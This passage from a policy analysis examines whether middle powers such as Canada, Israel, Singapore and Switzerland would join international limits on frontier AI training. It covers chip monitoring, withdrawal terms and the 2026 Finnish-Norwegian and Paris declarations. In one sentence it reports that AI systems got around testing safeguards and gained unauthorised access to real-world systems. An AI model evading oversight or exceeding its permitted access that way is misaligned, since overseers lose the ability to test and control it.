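- **Chips:** Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access.
- **Research:** Members would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers would help to detect violations.
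- **Enforcement:** Members would control exports of chips and the equipment for making them. Their intelligence agencies and police would help to find hidden chips.

In return for joining, a small state would face a lower risk of catastrophe and might also get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A state that refused could face sanctions or visa bans. The coalition would also be prepared to disrupt projects heading towards superintelligence.

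The proposed training limit of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, so it would affect countries that have no frontier developer. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the limit. Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model from the Canadian company Cohere, would have passed the limit after about 1.5 trillion tokens, much less text than developers normally use. Under these terms, Switzerland could no longer sign without giving something up, and Canada would face restrictions immediately.

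The rule on chips would have the widest effects in Singapore, because any data centre with more than a few racks of AI hardware would be monitored. It would also cover Israeli military and intelligence computing unless negotiators agreed on an exception, and an exception that large would worry everyone else.

After the United States and China had agreed, a small state's signature would hardly affect the outcome and the state would have little say in the rules, but waiting could bring sanctions, which makes *w* negative. With *d* = 0, *r* = 0.5, *c* = 3 and *w* = −5, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is −2, so the state joins promptly. The best time to bargain would be earlier, while the two governments were still working out what they could offer others.

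Scher and colleagues expect that such a coalition could attract nearly every other country, including reluctant ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports this view. The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations, and almost every state eventually joined. But France and China didn't join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never did. A few holdouts would matter more in AI if any of them could obtain enough chips. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

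### How members could leave

A small state considering an early commitment also needs to know how long that commitment will last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how a cap on training might end, assuming that China and all NATO countries sign. Finke reviewed earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most concentrated on how a single member could withdraw.

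Finke recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely train larger models, and members could withdraw only in extraordinary circumstances. This should make early membership more valuable, since founding members could influence how long the limits last. Finke also discusses the option of a council of safety experts that would have to approve any increase in the cap. Canadian and Swiss universities would have plenty of candidates for it.

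The proposed notice period for withdrawal is four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. This is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly started building one. The period is fairly short, near the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

An easy exit makes joining early less risky, because a small state can leave if the great powers fail to follow. But the great powers can leave just as easily. An American company could resume large training runs soon after the four-month notice period ended, while Singapore or Switzerland could not build a frontier developer even in several years. The right to withdraw is therefore much more useful to the countries that small states most want to restrain. A small state might do better with a longer notice period, even though the state would have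 to observe it too.

Finke also points out that developers who expect a fixed-term agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing for a burst of training. An early joiner would have accepted the limits for the whole period and might still face the race it wanted to prevent.

### If middle powers go first

Other countries could instead begin without the United States and China. In 2026, governments took a small step in this direction with two declarations. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. The signers noted that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

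They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with qualified outside evaluators, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also said UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. Støre went slightly further in the President of the Republic of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), saying that development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that allows people to keep control.

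French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the second, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November. About 50 people took part, including US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|
| Countries at launch | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
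| Added by 10 November | No additions confirmed | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Other signers | European Commission | Ten companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral AI, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and four research or civil society groups (Ifri, SaferAI, LawZero and AI Safety Connect) |
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Israel | Not listed | Not listed |
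| Singapore | Signed | Not listed |
| Switzerland | Not listed | Not listed |
| United States and China | Neither listed | Neither listed |

Published counts of the September signatories differ. The Finnish press release gives 22 leaders from 20 countries, which matches the official list. There are two more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries a day later. Either another country had joined by then or Finland was counted twice.

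The list for the Paris Call also grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the six governments that had joined at launch. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds the other three but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both declarations remained open to new signers.

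### What the signatories promised

The September declaration commits governments to very little. Most of it lists what the signers want companies, other governments and the UN to do. It gives no capability threshold and no date, and "explore creating" an institution is much weaker than agreeing to create one. A government could sign without changing any law or spending any money.

The Paris Call is more specific. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments also promise confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report serious risks without retaliation. This is probably the most concrete obligation on governments, because outsiders can check whether a channel exists. Governments only "recognize the need" for clear laws on legal liability for large-scale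 damage.

Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain a way of shutting down models under their control, including during training. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. Stanciuc notes that the signers set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The declaration also sets no limit on training.

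Even the wording on verification is uncertain. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version omits it from the same sentence. The omission may be a clerical error, but a treaty limiting training would require governments to agree on much more than whether to mention verification.

Neither declaration suggests that small states are especially eager to go first. Ten of the 20 countries that signed in September have fewer than ten million people, roughly the same proportion as in the UN. American treaty allies were more prominent. Eleven of the 20 belong to NATO, and Australia has its own defence treaty with the United States. These allies signed without Washington, but the text required little of them, and nothing shows that American officials objected.

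In May 2024, Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which governments acknowledged that frontier AI could pose severe risks. The United States signed too, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The United States did not join the September declaration or the Paris Call, and only two of the four states joined the declaration and only Canada joined the Call. This pattern fits the idea that American participation makes signing easier, but three statements with different hosts and aims cannot prove it.

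### Can a coalition without the great powers restrain anyone?

The best argument for a middle-power coalition is that it could restrict developers without first persuading their governments. American companies want customers in Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. If those countries all required the same tests before a company could sell a model, most developers would probably comply, and meeting one standard would be cheaper than meeting a dozen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already seem willing to work with such a group, since they signed the Paris Call.

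Such a coalition could also influence the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those machines need German optics, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials used in chip factories. The Netherlands and Germany signed the September declaration, and the Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris Call. If its members acted together, the coalition could in principle slow the growth of computing power everywhere, including in the United States.

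Anton Leicht objects that international instruments cannot bind the American government, and this objection is strong against limits on training. A company could train a model in Texas, use it internally and never offer it for sale in Europe. Restricting ASML's exports would be a drastic step against an ally, and Washington could retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts. If Leicht is right, *d* is close to zero for a state thinking of joining early.

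The objection is weaker for testing and incident reporting. A coalition can set conditions for selling models in its own markets and pool reports of incidents on its own territory without American consent. Canada or Singapore could reasonably join early for these benefits alone, even if the agreement never limited training. But such an agreement would give them only some protection against unsafe products, and little against the risks of a race to build frontier AI.

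A middle-power coalition could still prepare a text for the great powers to adopt later. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects coordination on AI to follow a crisis. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, partly because experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written voluntary guidelines on the subject. A coalition that had spent two years on testing methods and incident reports could be similarly useful after an AI disaster.

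If that is right, a small state should do the technical work early, even if it puts off accepting burdensome limits. Its influence would come from having a usable draft and trained inspectors when larger countries suddenly wanted them. This strategy could fail if the crisis were so severe that no agreement could repair the damage, or if the United States and China wrote their own rules in a hurry and ignored everyone else's. The incidents that the September signers cited were serious enough to produce a declaration within months, but not a treaty.

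Some leaders do not want to wait for a worse crisis. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had already called uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises.

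A deadline can make waiting less attractive, because a government that expects the rules to be settled by November 2027 has only about a year to influence them. But a Secretary-General cannot punish countries for missing it. The deadline will have more force if governments hold real negotiations at meetings already scheduled. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Geneva will host the next AI summit in June 2027.

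As host of the Geneva summit, Switzerland has an unusual opportunity to act early because it can propose what governments discuss. Linda de Ventura, a member of the Swiss parliament, and 14 colleagues filed a motion asking the government to use the summit to start negotiations on a binding agreement on severe AI risks. The government opposed the motion, though it partly shared their concern (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026). In July, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti had welcomed international governance of AI only if it was "minimal" (Swissinfo, *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*, 2026).

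## Do the predictions hold for Canada and Israel, which rely on the United States?

Canada and Israel have less freedom than Switzerland to choose their own policies, because the United States protects them and also builds most of the leading AI models. If reliance on the United States alone determined their choices, the two would behave alike. The table shows how they and the United States responded to nine texts about AI or autonomous weapons.

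| Text | United States | Canada | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| First UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | For | Abstained |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe AI convention, open from September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Not listed |
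| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | For | Against |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | Led it | Observed only | Signed |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Not listed | Signed | Not listed at launch |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Not listed | Signed | Not listed |

Israel took the same position as the United States on eight of the nine texts and was more reluctant on the other, the first resolution on autonomous weapons. Canada agreed with the United States on all four texts that date from the Biden administration and on none of the five since. Canada's own habits hardly changed over this period, and it kept signing declarations on AI safety after the United States stopped.

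Nine texts are a small sample, and only the Council of Europe convention is binding. Canada and the United States can also still agree on milder statements. In June 2025, for example, G7 leaders meeting in Canada endorsed a text on the economic benefits of AI. Still, the contrast between Canada and Israel is some initial evidence against shelter theory, which predicts that both countries would follow the United States.

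### Carney's speech in Davos

In *Davos 2026*, his January address to the World Economic Forum, Prime Minister Mark Carney (2026) argued that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He said Canada had prospered under American leadership and had mostly kept quiet when the strongest countries exempted themselves from the rules, but that this bargain no longer worked. He also said that countries hoping "compliance will buy safety" were wrong. In alliance theory, states that fear abandonment usually respond by showing more loyalty, and Carney was rejecting that response.

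His alternative was "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. He argued that a middle power bargaining alone with a much stronger state negotiates from weakness, and that middle powers that do this end up competing to be the most accommodating. He listed a partnership with the European Union, 12 other trade and security deals in six months, and new partnerships with China and Qatar.

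Carney's speech had one sentence on AI policy. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies. He did not mention AI safety or limits on training, so the speech is good evidence that Canada wants more independence in AI but no evidence that it wants restraint.

Carney also said countries "earn the right to principled stands" by making themselves less vulnerable to retaliation. A government that believed this would find other suppliers and markets first, and accept costly limits on AI later, if at all.

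Trump replied the next day that Canada "lives because of the United States".

### How far Canada follows Washington

Shelter theory predicts that Canada will accept American leadership when Washington offers it, and will otherwise wait. The first part of that prediction seemed to hold at the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the heads of the two companies proposed a US-led coalition on AI rules at a private lunch, and Carney agreed that the United States could lead one. The American government had forced Anthropic's best models offline five days earlier.

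The evidence is thin because it comes from two anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, and Carney's office did not immediately comment. Agreeing that a country "could" lead is also a small concession. Anthropic's chief executive wanted the partners to trade in chips without China, and there is no evidence that Carney accepted this. The Next Web notes that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

Canada also did not rely on American leadership alone. The G7 Research Group took the guest list as a sign that the G7's other members wanted technological independence. The chief executive of Canada's Cohere attended, as did the heads of French, German, Italian and Japanese AI firms.

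The second half of the prediction was less accurate. In September, the heads of leading AI companies called for government action on the dangers of AI, which Trump "vehemently" opposed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026). Carney signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models four days after that report and the Paris Call in November, both without the United States.

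The shelter prediction therefore fails for declarations, but it remains untested for binding limits, where the theory is supposed to be strongest. Washington has little reason to withhold chips or models from Canada over a declaration, but it might have reason to if a treaty restricted American companies there.

### Canada's rules and Canada's money

If Canada wanted binding rules above all, we would expect it to campaign for a treaty and accept legal obligations at home. Domestically, it has moved away from such obligations. In 2022, the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have imposed duties on "high-impact" systems, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), based partly on an interview with Canada's UN ambassador, David Lametti, says the government has replaced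 that approach with building its own capacity, passing laws against specific harms, and forming coalitions issue by issue.

The national strategy released in June 2026 fits that description. It commits $2.3 billion, mostly to pursue Canadian-controlled AI, and aims for 250,000 jobs and a national supercomputer by 2031. But it has no concrete timetable for safety regulation (Stan, 2026, *Canada unveils $2.3bn AI strategy with papal nudge on safety*). In September, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI was an existential risk, he said only that the government took all the risks seriously.

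Canada has similarly retreated from binding rules on autonomous weapons. In 2019, the government told its foreign minister to work for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Three years later, Canada joined the United States and four other allies in proposing non-binding principles. It has still voted for every General Assembly resolution on the subject, but those votes didn't require it to give anything up.

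The binding-rules prediction therefore fails so far. Canada has no binding evaluation duty for Cohere, though it could impose one without any foreign government's consent. US opposition may explain why Canada hasn't backed a treaty, since there is none to support and proposing one could be pointless. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

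Whether Canada free-rides is harder to judge. A free-rider would praise AI safety and let others pay for it, but Canada has paid for some. The June strategy gave Canada's AI safety institute $50 million. BNN Bloomberg reported that in September Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to develop AI that is safe by design. Any country could benefit if LawZero succeeded, so this is close to a best-shot good, which a free-rider would leave to others.

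Still, the money also brings Canada private benefits, since Bengio's work is based in Montreal and employs researchers who might otherwise leave. Paying scientists at home is also much easier than turning away investment. The simplest version of the free-riding account fails for Canada. The version developed for AI, which predicts that governments will share expertise generously but resist real losses, is untested because no agreement has yet required Canada to accept a loss.

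That request would be more painful now than it was a year ago. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, links the signing to Canada's plan to put up to $1.6 billion into Cohere, which also signed the Paris Call. A limit that stopped Cohere from training larger models would reduce the value of that investment. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta has also committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta, while the Canadian government has promised C$2 billion for computing power. Inspecting the data centre would mean confronting a major investor and, quite possibly, the American government.

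### Hedging against the protector

According to hedging theory, a formal ally such as Canada can't be ambiguous about which great power it supports. This is right on military matters. Carney called Canada's commitment to NATO's mutual-defence clause "unwavering" and is spending heavily on Arctic radar, submarines and aircraft. By Lim and Cooper's strict definition, Canada is not hedging between the United States and China.

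Canada is, however, hedging against its reliance on the United States. It was the first country outside the EU to join SAFE, a European programme for buying weapons jointly, according to *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. It also won concessions for Canadian firms in EU public procurement (Semafor, *Middle powers chart new alliances, pivoting from US and China*, 2026). In April, Canada and Finland agreed to expand computing capacity and explore joint work on frontier models, with safety as a founding principle (AI Governance Tracker, 2026). Lametti gave the motive when he said Canada did not want to depend on cloud giants "south of the border".

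China is part of this insurance, though mainly in trade. In January, Canada agreed to admit a limited number of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff in return for better access for its canola, and Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a full trade deal with Beijing. Carney met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 17 November, their second meeting in China in 2026, according to Global News' *Carney meets with President Xi in Shenzhen, China ahead of APEC summit* (2026).

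By Kuik's broader definition, then, the hedging prediction holds, although Canada is hedging against its own ally. Turning to Europe protects Canada only partly because, as Semafor points out, Europe still relies on American security guarantees.

### Carney in Shenzhen

Carney had an unusually good chance to act as a broker at the November summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies. He met Xi one day and Trump the next, as Canada continued to deepen its trade with China (Richardson (2026), in *CTV News in China*). Between the two meetings, he called the lack of global AI governance "an enormous risk" and said that frameworks were overdue.

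Canada's account of the meeting with Xi said the two leaders would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance, but it named no organisation or timetable, as EconoTimes reports. Carney suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. These are sensible first steps, but they had no organiser. According to BNN Bloomberg's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), Xi called for keeping technology development open, and rivalry between the great powers overshadowed both AI and trade at the summit.

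The brokerage prediction fails on the evidence so far, since none of the signs of real brokerage has appeared, although two weeks is a short time to expect results. Neither great power is known to have asked Canada to mediate, and neither changed its position after talking to Carney. Canada also joined the two declarations, which a careful broker might have avoided in order to look impartial.

### Early joiner, hedger or middle-power leader?

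Canada's conduct can be read in three ways, and advisers in Ottawa have been arguing over much the same question. On 16 June, the day before the G7 lunch, officials and AI policy experts met at the British High Commission to discuss an international AI safety report that Bengio oversees, on condition that their remarks not be attributed to them. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes one adviser as saying that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser also thought the Davos speech had led to little.

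This is the problem that one state's signature makes too little difference. The adviser concluded, in line with the theory, that Canada would need a coalition before its position carried weight. Another participant, who had recently visited California, said that many people building frontier models wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they doubted the American government's good faith. That account is second-hand and anonymous, but if it is true, a coalition would have supporters inside the companies it wanted to restrain.

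The two declarations came after this discussion, so Canada has arguably begun to do what the adviser wanted. By late October, 29 countries had backed the September call (Bello 2026, *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*), up from 20 at its launch. Bello wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand information about unreleased models that companies use internally, which would be a more serious request than anything in either declaration.

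Future decisions should make it easier to tell the three readings apart:

- **If Canada is an early joiner,** it will accept obligations that hurt before the United States does. A binding evaluation duty for Cohere would count, as would inspections of Meta's data centre in Alberta.
- **If Canada is hedging,** its interest in coalitions should fade once Washington offers dependable access to models and calls off the trade war. It would also ask for any limit to exempt publicly funded computing.
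- **If Canada is a middle-power leader,** it will write the text, recruit other countries and persist when Washington objects. It did this with landmines. In October 1996, its foreign minister surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a treaty within about a year, and they did.

By the last standard, Canada's AI diplomacy looks cautious. It signed both declarations, but Finland and Norway launched one and France hosted the other. Hedging explains the spending best, since the June strategy, the Cohere investment and the new European ties would all make sense even if AI posed no catastrophic risk. The LawZero money is the main exception. Canada has signed early when a text committed it to little, which is only weak evidence that it would join a binding agreement early.

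Canada's incentives may also be shifting against restraint. According to the RUSI commentary, Canada and Britain should stop competing over ever-larger models and concentrate on using AI well. If Canada took this advice, it could accept a training limit and lose little, but it will have more to lose each year if it keeps investing in Cohere and discussing frontier models with Finland.

### Israel's agreements with Washington

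Israel also depends on the United States for protection, and has responded by moving closer to it. In July 2025, the two governments signed a memorandum on energy and AI that covered electricity for data centres, AI tools for cyber defence and joint pilot projects (Department of the Interior's *U.S. and Israel Pledge to Work Together to Unleash AI Innovation*). In January 2026, according to its prime minister's office, Israel became the first country to sign a joint AI declaration with the United States (Report's *Israel becomes first country to sign joint AI declaration with US*, 2026).

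The January agreement is mostly about building technology. Alhurra describes it as a framework for cooperation on research, computing infrastructure and biotechnology. Erez Askar, the retired brigadier general who heads Israel's new national AI directorate, said it would include joint laboratories in Israel (Steidler, in *Israel and America Up Their AI Collaboration*). At the signing, Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar argued that technological leadership had become inseparable from national security, and presented Israel as a strategic asset to the United States against Iran, Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis (JNS, in *US Israel launch strategic partnership on AI in Jerusalem*).

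Sa'ar's argument is a clear example of a small state seeking shelter. A small state that fears abandonment tries to make itself useful so that its protector has a reason to stay. Integration can also make it harder for the small state to leave. *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, a Jerusalem Strategic Tribune essay by a former State Department adviser, argues that a country which builds on American chips, clouds and models takes on switching costs that last for decades. The semiconductor plant planned for Israel has a 99-year lease. The essay presents this long-term commitment as a benefit, but the same switching costs would make it very expensive for Israel to defy Washington over an AI treaty.

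The shelter prediction holds for Israel on nearly every text in the table, but again, nobody has tested it on binding limits. The theory predicts that Israel would join quickly if the United States did, but Israel's position on weapons gives some reason to doubt that.

### Why Israel resists rules on military AI

In UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, Israeli diplomats have argued for years that existing laws of war are enough, that a ban would be premature, and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Israel abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023 and again in 2024, although the United States voted in favour both times. By 2025 the United States had changed its position, and both countries voted against. The abstentions matter more than the shared vote because they show that Israel was reluctant before the United States, its protector, was.

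The General Assembly's broader resolutions on AI are much less informative. In March 2024 it adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and neither Canada nor Israel objected. That resolution did not cover military uses.

The binding-rules account predicts that an insecure state will be especially keen on law, but Israel's government has several reasons not to be. The country has about a ninth of Iran's population, so it relies on technology to make up for a shortage of soldiers, and its forces have used AI to suggest targets in Gaza. The military says officers make the final decisions, but a human rights treaty or an inspection could still restrict how those systems work.

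Several of Israel's enemies, including Hezbollah and the Houthis, could not join a treaty because they are not states. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but international inspectors later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. An Israeli official can reasonably doubt that an AI agreement would be more reliable, particularly since software is easier to hide than nerve gas.

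If Israel gave up a military advantage, it could suffer for it in the next war, perhaps within months. Restraint on frontier AI would lower the chance of a global disaster, but Israel would share that benefit with everyone else and could not observe it. The earlier formula for early joining puts rough numbers on this. If success is worth 100, influence over the rules 2 and waiting 3, a state that loses 1 by joining will join if its signature raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. If inspections of military computing raised that loss to 20, the signature would have to add more than 21 points, which no Israeli signature could do.

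These arguments are much stronger against rules on weapons than against a cap on frontier training. Israel has no frontier developer, so such a cap would not take away any system its army now uses. It might also help Israel by keeping dangerous models out of Iran's reach. Verification would still be the main difficulty, but a way to check military data centres without exposing their work would make a cap much easier for Israel to accept.

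Israel's signing of the Council of Europe's AI convention is the main evidence that it does not oppose all AI rules. But Israel signed alongside the United States, so its signature shows only that it will accept broad civilian rules when the United States approves and its own army is exempt. The binding-rules prediction fails for military AI, and a single unratified convention is too little evidence that it holds for civilian AI.

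### Would Israel free-ride, hedge or broker?

Israel's nuclear policy suggests how it might free-ride. It has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it benefits when the treaty restrains its neighbours and wants strict inspections of Iran. Under an AI agreement, Israel could similarly support controls on Iranian access to chips while keeping inspectors out of its own territory. Yet Israel has borne some of the burden of stopping proliferation itself by bombing reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, though most governments would not regard those strikes as a contribution to a treaty. The free-riding prediction is untested for AI because there is no restraint regime for Israel to exploit.

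If Israel were hedging, it would keep its options open with China. It once tried to, but in 2000 it cancelled the sale of an airborne radar system to China under American pressure, and after a second dispute, over drones, it tightened its controls on defence exports. Trade with China continues, and a Chinese company has run a container terminal in Haifa since 2021. But Israel has joined an American technology group that screens investment and restricts sensitive exports. The hedging prediction therefore fails, as Lim and Cooper's definition would suggest for a state with so little room for ambiguity.

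Israel is not trying to broker between the United States and China either, so that prediction also fails. American officials do claim a different kind of diplomatic success for Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, says in an interview quoted in *Washington and Jerusalem sign landmark AI and critical technologies pact* (Azriel, 2026) that "shared supply chains are actually more powerful than shared ideology". Pax Silica has brought Israel into the same group as Qatar, but with Washington as the broker and Israel as one of the parties.

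### Why one protector produced two policies

Canada and Israel differ most obviously in the threats they face. Israel has fought a series of wars since October 2023, including direct exchanges with Iran. Canada has no hostile neighbour, and the most immediate pressure on its economy comes from its protector, the United States, which has imposed heavy tariffs and whose president has talked of annexing Canada. Carney warned in June that others could "weaponise" AI against Canadians (South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026)). Canada's dependence on American AI is part of the danger it faces, while Israel relies on American AI mainly as a defence against other dangers.

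But threat can't fully explain Israel's caution. Finland has a long border with Russia, relies on NATO and belongs to Pax Silica, yet its president and Norway's prime minister launched the September call. Estonia and Latvia also signed it. Those countries are not at war and can also turn to European partners. Israel has no such alternative to the United States, which may explain its caution better than danger alone.

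The two governments also have different reasons to trust or distrust Washington. In June, five months after Carney warned about this sort of dependence, the United States cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, including Canadians. The shutdown increased distrust of American AI in Europe as well, according to Newsday (2026). The Biden administration held back a shipment of heavy bombs to Israel in 2024, and in September 2025 Microsoft disabled services that an Israeli intelligence unit had used to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. However, the United States then fought alongside Israel against Iran.

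Israel has responded to this uncertainty by tightening its relationship with the United States. The two countries have opened talks on gradually replacing American military aid with joint investment, research and production (Israel Ministry of Defense's *U.S. and Israel Move to Redefine Their Defense Partnership*). This should reduce Israel's dependence on American budgets but increase its dependence on American technology. Canada has more alternatives to relying on the United States than Israel does, and is spending its money on them.

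Domestic politics pushes Canada and Israel further apart. Anger at Trump helped Carney win Canada's 2025 election, so distance from Washington is popular there. A campaign statement published by ControlAI calls on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement prohibiting superintelligence. Its signers include Liberal and Conservative members of parliament, the Bloc Québécois and several senators. Two of the Liberals, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, are former cabinet ministers. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps the two most famous scientists to warn about AI, also live in Canada.

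Israel's technology industry accounts for about half of the country's exports and depends heavily on American investors and buyers. The government chose a retired general to run its AI directorate, whose task is to make Israel a global leader. A minister who proposed limits on AI would have to justify them to both the army and the country's most successful industry.

Canada and Israel differ in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor matters. A change within one country would be more informative. If a new American administration restored dependable trade and access to models, and Canada kept signing declarations that the United States did not, distrust of Washington would look less important than concern about AI. A lasting peace between Israel and Iran would similarly test how much threat matters.

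### Could China accept either as a broker?

Israel could not plausibly broker between the blocs, and it does not seem to want to. Chinese officials would see a country that gets some of its AI laboratories, weapons and diplomatic support from the United States, and that has twice given up or restricted military sales to China because the United States insisted.

Canada has a slightly better chance, partly because it stayed out of Pax Silica. Chinese leaders evidently think Carney is worth talking to, and neither declaration he signed was aimed at China. But in 2018, Canada arrested an executive of the Chinese company Huawei at the request of the United States, and China detained two Canadians for almost three years. This was a clear case of alliance entrapment, and Chinese leaders have good reason to remember that Canada sided with the United States. Canada also shares intelligence with the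 United States, so Chinese leaders would be unwise to let a Canadian laboratory inspect their data centres.

Canada's more immediate problem may be its relations with the United States. The American president is fighting a trade war with Canada and resented Carney's speech in Davos, so he is unlikely to choose Carney as an intermediary. Canada would do better to offer individuals, such as Bengio, than to offer its government as a broker. Experts nominated by about 30 countries, including China, have advised on Bengio's safety report, so he has contacts that no Canadian minister has. But he also campaigns for a particular outcome, and American officials who oppose limits on AI might accept his evidence more readily than they would accept him as chair of any talks.

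## Do the predictions hold for Singapore and Switzerland, which have no great-power ally?

Singapore and Switzerland are better placed than Canada or Israel to mediate between the United States and China, because neither has an alliance with a great power and both already present themselves as go-betweens. RSIS reports that Singapore has earned the nickname "Digital Switzerland" by hosting major American and Chinese technology companies. Albert Rösti, the member of Switzerland's governing Federal Council responsible for the country's AI summit, calls Switzerland a neutral intermediary.

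The two governments nevertheless behaved very differently in 2026. Singapore signed the September call for control of frontier models and raised the idea of a UN treaty, while Switzerland signed neither of the year's two declarations at launch and asked for "minimal" global rules. The verdicts in the table rest mostly on speeches and non-binding texts, because nobody has yet asked either government to accept a limit that would harm its interests.

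| Account | Prediction for Singapore | Verdict | Prediction for Switzerland | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Lean towards the United States without always waiting for it | Holds, though the prediction was loose | Follow the European Union | Fails for declarations |
| Binding rules | Push for a treaty and sign early | Holds in speeches; untested on limits | Push for a treaty and sign early | Fails so far |
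| Free-riding | Share expertise but resist checks on data centres | Holds on expertise; untested on checks | Sign most readily, because it gives up least | Fails for declarations |
| Hedging | Approve broad principles and keep ties with both powers | Holds | Approve broad principles but delay binding limits | Fails on principles; holds on delay |
| Brokerage | Bring Washington and Beijing to terms without taking sides | Fails so far | The same | Untested until the 2027 summit |

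### What the Singapore Consensus agreed

Singapore made its best-known attempt to bring the two sides together in April 2025, when American and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods were above 100 percent. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. They included American participants from OpenAI, Anthropic, MIT and Stanford, and Chinese participants from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Government-backed safety institutes in both countries also sent experts.

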